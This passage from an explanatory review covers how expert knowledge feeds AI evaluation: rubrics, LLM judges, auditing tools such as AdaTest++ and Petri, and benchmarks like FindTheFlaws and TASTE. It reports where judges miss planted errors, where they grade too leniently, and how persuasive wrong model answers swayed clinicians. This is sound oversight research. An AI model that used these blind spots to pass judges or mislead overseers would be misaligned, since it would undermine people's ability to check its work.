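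If experts have written rubrics for many cases, a model can use them as examples when it writes one for a new case. Dhole tested this with HealthBench. For each new conversation, a program found the 20 most similar ones and gave their physician-written rubrics to Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, which then wrote a rubric for the new conversation.

By one measure of similarity, the share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%. The correlation between scores based on the model's rubrics and scores based on the physicians' also rose, from 0.43 without examples to 0.47 with rubrics from random conversations and 0.55 with rubrics from similar ones. So the model benefited from the content of related rubrics as well as from seeing what a rubric looks like. But it also wrote redundant criteria more often, such as one that rewarded an answer for recommending a transfer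 and another that penalized it for not doing so.

Some of the improvement came from fixing a simpler mistake, which was subtracting points for good behavior. Without examples, the model's rubric for the woman in labor did this in five criteria, including one that gave −5 points to an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management". Its positive and negative points each add up to 17, so a perfect answer would score zero. The model probably made this mistake in many of its rubrics, because they gave an average score slightly below zero on 300 conversations, compared with 0.37 for the physicians' rubrics. Random examples were enough to raise the average to 0.40. A stronger model might not make this mistake, and would then gain less from the examples.

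### Criteria that judges apply badly

An LLM judge may apply some of an expert's criteria well and others badly, which an overall score would hide. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria. It was right 87% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether an answer was factually accurate. On four graded scales, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the right level only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. It recognized 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

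A language model wrote both the conversations and the correct grades, so this test doesn't measure how well the judge would match an expert. The set also contained only one yes-or-no criterion, which may have been easy for other reasons. On real college chemistry exams, the same judge agreed with human graders on 78.0% of yes-or-no decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded answers. An older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on graded answers reached 86.8%, another case where training on many examples worked better than instructions. On AI-written research reports, two judges disagreed on 14–15% of the criteria asking for lists or depth and on 28% of those asking for critical analysis.

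Cultural knowledge is a harder test because much of it is what sounds right to people who grew up with it. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 questions with rubrics and graded three models' answers. Five LLM judges then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

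One question asked what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes. The nicknames come from the notes' colors, red and green. A correct answer could earn 37 points, including 10 for each name and 4 for natural Iraqi phrasing. Meta's Muse Spark earned no points and lost 26 for errors such as inventing a nickname for another note, so it scored −70%. The specialists had to state the facts in the criteria, writing "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" rather than "Mentions the capital of Canada", for example. A judge could therefore check the nicknames without any knowledge of Iraqi slang, but grading the phrasing would require familiarity with the dialect.

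On average, the judges' scores differed from the specialists' by 10 to 13 percentage points. Four of the five judges were too lenient. All five were 1.8 to 4.8 points less accurate on cultural questions than on language questions. Abdoli and colleagues attribute this to implicit criteria, which require a native speaker's judgment. The explanation is plausible and fits Collins's idea that people learn some things only by living in a group. But the researchers have not yet compared the judges' errors on explicit and implicit criteria, and only one of the eleven criteria in the banknote rubric was implicit. Only one specialist graded each answer, so it is also unclear how much two specialists would have differed.

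In one respect, the test was easier than real oversight, because the judges only had to confirm errors that specialists had already found. The specialists wrote the negative criteria after reading each answer and listed only errors it contained. Most judges were still too lenient. A judge that said yes to every negative criterion would have matched the specialists each time, so this part of the test can't show whether judges raise false alarms.

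### Trade-offs that criteria don't settle

Even a judge that scores every criterion correctly may not know which of two answers is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A mentions two ways to travel and what they cost. Answer B recommends one way in a few words. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | A | B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
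|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 35% | 15% |
| Mentions cost | Yes | No | 35% | 15% |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 15% | 35% |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 15% | 35% |

With the first set of weights, A wins by 70% to 30%, and with the second, B wins by the same margin. If the rubric allows either set, it doesn't determine a winner, and a judge that picks one is using a preference that isn't in the rubric.

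The researchers tested GPT-6.1-sol on 200 pairs with conflicts like this, showing each pair in both orders. Without instructions on how to handle conflicts, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those (30% of all trials) it didn't state what trade-off it had made. When given a rule to name no winner if criteria conflict, it never named one. Six weaker judges that didn't reason before answering broke the same rule on 9% to 81% of conflicts, even when they received the correct score for every criterion. Whenever one of them chose the same answer in both orders, that answer met more criteria than the other, although the judges had been told not to decide by majority.

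People can also apply the same criteria differently. In a collection of human ratings, four people compared each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall verdict. Pan and colleagues looked at pairs where one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so no trade-off was necessary. A person's own scores predicted the wrong overall winner in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, while the average scores of the other three people did so in 28.8%. The criteria evidently covered what mattered to each person, but someone else's scores were a poor substitute for the person's own. A team that gives an expert's criteria to a judge should therefore compare the judge's scores with the expert's on each criterion, as well as their final verdicts.

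HealthBench settles trade-offs by adding up points, so good advice can make up for dangerous advice. Suppose an answer to the woman in labor met all nine positive criteria but also recommended pulling hard on the baby's head, which carries a 10-point penalty. It would score 65 out of 75, or 87%, though a physician might consider the whole answer unacceptable. To reflect that judgment, the rubric would need a separate rule, such as one that fails any answer containing certain errors.

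Experts who can't give exact weights may be able to give a range. In another collection of human ratings with four criteria, the researchers let each criterion's weight vary between 20% and 40%, and named a winner only if every permitted combination favored the same answer. This decided 80.5% of the comparisons, compared with 78.0% when they named a winner only if no criteria conflicted. The extra verdicts disagreed with the raters 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the rest. The researchers also tried inferring ranges from up to four of each person's earlier choices, much as judgment analysts infer weights from ratings, but this was less reliable, with 15% of the extra verdicts wrong.

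### Criteria that experts discover while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often don't know what they want before the judge begins, unlike the experts discussed so far. The paper introduced EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible tests for each one, either as code or as instructions to an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that best match those marks.

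Nine people who used language models in their work tried EvalGen, a tool that chooses tests of model outputs to match a user's grades. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before seeing outputs. This is a practical problem for tools like EvalGen, because a test chosen to match a user's early grades may reflect standards the user has since abandoned.

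*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that domain experts also changed and added to their criteria after seeing outputs. The paper raises the question of whether the experts had discovered what they cared about or were just reacting to those particular outputs. For example, an expert who sees three wordy answers in a row may add a criterion about length that hardly matters for the next hundred answers.

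*RubricBench* shows that criteria written in advance can still be very useful, since its annotators never saw the answers their rubrics would grade. But they had to anticipate what a request required, which is much easier than anticipating every way an answer could go wrong. That is presumably why the Arabic specialists wrote their positive criteria beforehand and their negative ones afterwards. The pathologists who corrected their system case by case avoided this problem because they never had to state all their criteria at once.

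In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) recommend revising a rubric during use, and they built a tool that also grades the rubric itself. Revision doesn't guarantee a better rubric, and it makes scores from before and after a change hard to compare unless someone regrades the old outputs. To test a revision, a team could let experts revise their criteria on one batch of outputs, then have the judge grade a new batch with both the old and the revised version. The experts would grade the new batch without using either rubric, and the better version would be the one whose scores came closer to theirs.

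## AI auditors guided by human experts

A rubric is useful only once there is an answer to grade. To find where a model fails, someone also has to think of questions it will answer badly. An expert who suspects a particular weakness can guide this search, and a language model can write far more questions to test for it than the expert could.

### From a suspicion to a batch of tests

AdaTest, a tool that Ribeiro and Lundberg introduced in 2022, divides the search between a person and a language model:

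1. The person writes a few tests. For a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative, these would be sentences it might mislabel.
2. The language model writes more tests like them.
3. The tool runs the new tests on the system under examination.
4. The person discards unsuitable tests, marks the others as passed or failed, and sorts them into topics.
5. The language model writes another batch similar to the tests she saved.

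In this version, the person can't tell the language model which similarity matters. Suppose a classifier mislabels a sentence about someone who missed a wedding. The person may suspect that the word "but" confused the classifier, while the language model keeps writing sentences about weddings.

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, describe AdaTest++, which lets users request tests in plain language. They also wanted to teach experts' search methods to people with less experience, so they watched six researchers who had each studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. Each expert spent about 40 minutes looking for errors in a sentiment classifier while thinking aloud.

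The experts used two main strategies. They tested for weaknesses they already knew about, such as sarcasm, stereotypes and sentences with "not". When they found an error, they also guessed its cause and tested the guess. One expert saw the classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected it would mislabel any sentence that starts with good news and ends with bad.

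Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five templates for instructing the language model:

| Template | How an expert had used the idea |
|---|---|
| Write a test in a certain style that refers to a certain feature | Asked for stereotypes about religion |
| Write a test with a certain phrase or style, based on an example | Asked for praise without obviously positive words, such as "She navigates competing interests" |
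| Fill the gap in a sentence | "The employee gives their best effort but…", followed by a mild fault |
| Write tests similar to the selected ones | Looked for more failures like a few chosen ones |
| List the types of test in a subject | Asked for controversial topics on Reddit |

The templates record how the experts searched but little of what they suspected. A user still has to fill the gaps, and much of the experts' skill was knowing what to put in them.

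### What six new auditors found

Six employees of a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for bias in Microsoft's Azure sentiment classifier, and three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3. This table shows the average number of failures each person found, by the source of the test:

| Source of the test | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
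|---|---|---|
| The participant wrote it | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| AdaTest's original method | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| A template based on the experts' strategies | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| All sources (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 27.6 | 19.6 |

One participant suspected that the classifier would "read negativity into the explanation" of a socially stigmatized situation. The participant used a template to ask a language model for explanatory sentences about a person's criminal history, and eight of the resulting tests failed. The participant then tried the same idea on sentences about religion. Human hypotheses are supposed to guide the search in this way, with the person proposing causes and the language model supplying examples.

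The templates produced 37% of the failures in both tasks, but this doesn't show that they helped, because nobody did the same task without them. Participants found 0.83 failures per minute, compared with 0.6 to 2 in earlier studies of AdaTest. Those studies gave people an easier task, with a specific topic and some tests to start from, so the comparison also doesn't show whether the templates helped.

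The participants also decided for themselves what counted as a failure. Some failures were clear, such as the bot's statement that there is no scientific proof that the Earth is round. Others were debatable, such as its opinion that the best band is "probably Radiohead", which Rastogi and colleagues interpret as a possible preference for Western culture. Participants could mark a test "Not sure", and those who tested the bot did so about six times each. Rastogi and colleagues added this option partly because people's standards change as they label examples, as Shankar's users of EvalGen also found.

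Some participants searched only for evidence that they were right. Two who suspected that the bot was bad at arithmetic didn't save the arithmetic tests it passed. Another asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons, but not for neutral sentences about Mormons, so the biased wording might have caused a negative label. An auditor can avoid this by writing a matching set of tests that the model should pass if the hypothesis is right. For the wedding sentence, these could be sentences that contain "but" and only good news.

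Other participants couldn't turn a suspicion into an instruction. One said, "There is a goldmine in here somewhere," but didn't know how to phrase the request. An interviewer could help by asking what made the subject seem promising.

### What an auditing agent takes from people

Newer tools leave more of the work to the AI auditor. With Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation or behavior to investigate. The auditor works out the details, plays the user, simulates any software tools, and holds a multi-turn conversation with the model under test. Another model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception.

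People therefore decide which failures to look for and how to judge them, while the AI writes the scenario, conducts the dialogue and makes the first assessment of the results. But an AI auditor can follow excellent instructions, provoke the failure and still not recognize it. Researchers can measure its ability to recognize failures separately, by checking whether it finds errors that specialists have already marked in a set of answers.

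### Errors that specialists located and explained

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long answers about medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Specialists checked the answers, and most of the flawed ones come with a note of where the error is or what is wrong. Researchers can therefore test whether an AI auditor detects that an answer is flawed and whether it can identify the flaw.

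The errors came from several sources. Recchia and colleagues mostly chose medical questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and clinicians explained what was wrong with its reasoning. For graduate-level science, 20 specialists, most of them with PhDs, edited false solutions to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the internet. For law, surgery and Lojban, two or three specialists checked each answer sentence by sentence, and a sentence counted as flawed only if at least two objected.

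This table shows how often the best model and the human experts identified the error in flawed material. A language model decided whether each explanation matched the specialists' own.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% |
| Legal answers | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery answers | 82% | 85% |
| Answers about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a computer program | 77% | 60% |
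| Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The models did about as well as the experts or better in every row of the table. They date from 2025 or earlier and include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so current models can probably find more faults. But the table takes the best of eight models for each kind of material, which makes the models look better, and the human figures usually come from one person. Two specialists can also describe different faults in the same answer without either being wrong.

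The medical result probably exaggerates the models' advantage. The questions came from a published collection, so the models may have seen the correct answers in training. The clinicians didn't have the answer key, and they read GPT-4's persuasive explanation while deciding. In the comparison, a clinician flagged only 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the sound ones. One clinician agreed with GPT-4 on 69% of the first 149 questions. After learning that GPT-4 got only about 20% of the remaining questions right, the clinician still agreed with it on 58% of them. The radiologists who gave up correct readings had the same trouble.

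The last row of the table matters most for oversight. It covers arguments that were right about whether a program worked but gave a bad explanation. An auditor that checks only the verdict would pass all of them, and even the best model found the specialists' objection less than half the time. Models also differed in whether they could explain a correct suspicion. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones but worse at identifying the error. A developer who saw only GPT-4o's verdicts would miss this weakness.

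### Wrong rules behind right numbers

In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) collected experts' explanations of errors in solutions to engineering problems. Five language models, from Llama 3.1 70B to Claude Opus 4.7, wrote 300 solutions to 60 problems. Three specialists in the relevant branch of engineering labeled every step of each solution. They marked steps as incorrect 1,042 times and wrote a reason each time. They agreed well on which steps were wrong (kappa = 0.78).

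The step labels record errors that an overall judgment would have missed. When the specialists judged a solution's reasoning as a whole, their verdict almost always matched the one they gave its final answer. Yet they had marked 178 incorrect steps in solutions whose final answers were correct. All but three were calculation slips, so the collection couldn't show whether an AI judge would notice a misunderstood principle behind a correct answer.

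Gull and colleagues therefore planted 60 such errors, each misstating a rule or formula without changing any numbers. In an invented example, a step might state that a beam is safe if the stress on it exceeds the limit, then continue with the correct calculation. The judges' instructions included the question, the correct solution and definitions of the error types. Even so, the four LLM judges labeled at most about a third of the planted steps as errors. The best figure rises to 33 of 60 if the vague label "Other" counts as a detection. The judges raised no false alarms on the original steps.

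The judges may have relied on the numbers, which all matched. An engineer can see that the sentence about the beam is backwards without checking the numbers. The judges also had instructions to accept a valid step that took a different route, which may have made them lenient. The instructions did not include the specialists' written reasons, so this experiment can't show whether those reasons would have helped.

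### Whether models share researchers' taste

Unlike an engineering formula, a research plan can't be checked against a reference to see whether it is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. This matters for oversight because developers want AI systems to do more of this research, and a person or a model will have to judge the ideas those systems produce.

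Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals on 45 questions. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, and four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first they hardly agreed at all. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgments in which the researcher expressed strong confidence, but no better than chance for the rest. The recordings show why they had disagreed:

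| Main reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere | 23% |
| Different views of what makes a proposal valuable | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text, or doubt about how far a proposal answered the question | 11% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

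Researchers can correct a misreading or learn about earlier work by discussing their disagreements. Disagreements that come from different expectations about future AI systems are harder to settle. A label such as "4 out of 5" doesn't show which of these reasons led to it.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The 19 models they tested chose it between 41% and 60% of the time. Only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did better than chance, and only narrowly.

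Newer models weren't reliably better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Opus 4.5, released eight months earlier, scored 54%.

The models scored low partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. The researchers' rubric, which the models were also given, warned against this, so a model can fail to apply an expert's instruction even when the instruction is in its prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs. The models' answers also changed with the order of the two proposals, which has no bearing on their quality.

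The test has limits as a measure of research judgment. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model partly has to predict that person's taste. The labels also record which proposals researchers preferred rather than which projects would have succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little computation and could not search the web. If neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion, more effort might change both scores.

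### Giving models the researchers' comments

Baig and colleagues also tried showing the models what the researchers had thought of other proposals. These examples included the full proposals, the scores, the rankings and any written comments, from before and after the discussions. The test pairs came from questions that were not among the examples. These are the results for five models:

| Model | No help | Rubric | Rubric and examples |
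|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| Average | 47% | 55% | 55% |

The rubric helped all five models. Adding examples helped two and hurt three, and the average stayed the same. Kimi K3's 66% is higher than Fable 5's 60% in the main test but below the human estimate. With 92 pairs, a difference of seven points is about six pairs, so chance could explain much of the variation between models.

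The models' explanations suggest that they often relied on shortcuts they had picked up from the examples, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. They had not learned how to judge an unfamiliar idea.

The models always received the experts' reasons together with scores and rankings, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of the reasons. Researchers could test it by giving one group of models the scores alone and another group the same scores with the comments. They could also ask the experts for fuller explanations, since a short comment on a proposal may leave out the expectation that decided the score.

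### Knowledge that the human evaluators had

When a person and an AI system find errors together, their success may come from the person knowing some answers that the AI didn't, rather than from how they worked together. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamined an influential 2022 experiment in which people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The participants had reported using strategies such as cross-examining the model.

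On the factual questions, many participants may simply have answered from their own knowledge when they could and accepted the model's answer otherwise. Longer questioning doesn't seem to explain their success, because they were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. However, they may have asked more about the hardest questions, which would lower the accuracy of long conversations even if questioning helped.

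An invented example shows what this strategy can achieve. A person answers 100 four-option questions. She knows the answers to 40, and guessing would get her 15 of the other 60. An older model correctly answers 30 of the 40 she knows and 39 of the other 60, while a newer model correctly answers 38 and 54.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55 | 55 |
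| Model alone | 69 | 92 |
| Person answers what she knows and otherwise accepts the model's answer | 79 | 94 |

With the older model, the pair does much better than either alone, even though the person only finds faults in arguments she could already have answered. With the newer model, her knowledge adds only two correct answers. Recchia and colleagues conclude that the pair's advantage shrinks as models become more capable, and that an oversight method should have to do better than simply deferring to the model.

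In their own experiments, they tried to reduce the role of prior knowledge. In the first, 192 people answered questions that were difficult for non-specialists with the help of a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

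In the second experiment, participants checked the model's answers online, and half of them also received its advice on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Like the radiologists, people who had already seen a machine's wrong answer didn't reliably reject it, even with time and evidence.

The participants were not experts, so these results don't show that specialists have nothing to add. But the results do affect which knowledge is worth asking experts for. A fact from a textbook is likely to lose its value as models learn it. Knowledge of what an author meant by a question, or how a particular baby usually behaves, may stay useful for longer because it may not be in any text a model was trained on.

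### Testing an auditor with and without experts' cues

None of these studies isolates what an AI auditor gains from cues elicited from experts. AdaTest++ had no comparison group, *FindTheFlaws* tested models without such cues, and *TASTE* mixed experts' comments with their scores. The guidebook experiment came closer, but its task was to recognize AI-written prose, not to find faults in it.

Researchers could use the engineering solutions to run the comparison. They would give one copy of an AI judge the solutions to some of the problems, along with the specialists' reasons why certain steps are wrong. A second copy would get the same solutions with the wrong steps marked but not explained. Both copies would then look for planted errors in solutions to the other problems. If the first copy found more errors without raising more false alarms, the explanations would account for the improvement.

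Testing the search for failures itself would need a different experiment. One auditor would receive experts' suspicions about a system, and another would generate its own. Both would get the same number of attempts, and specialists would confirm the failures without knowing which auditor had found them. Researchers would also need to repeat either experiment with a more capable auditor, since it may already use the cues that helped the earlier one.
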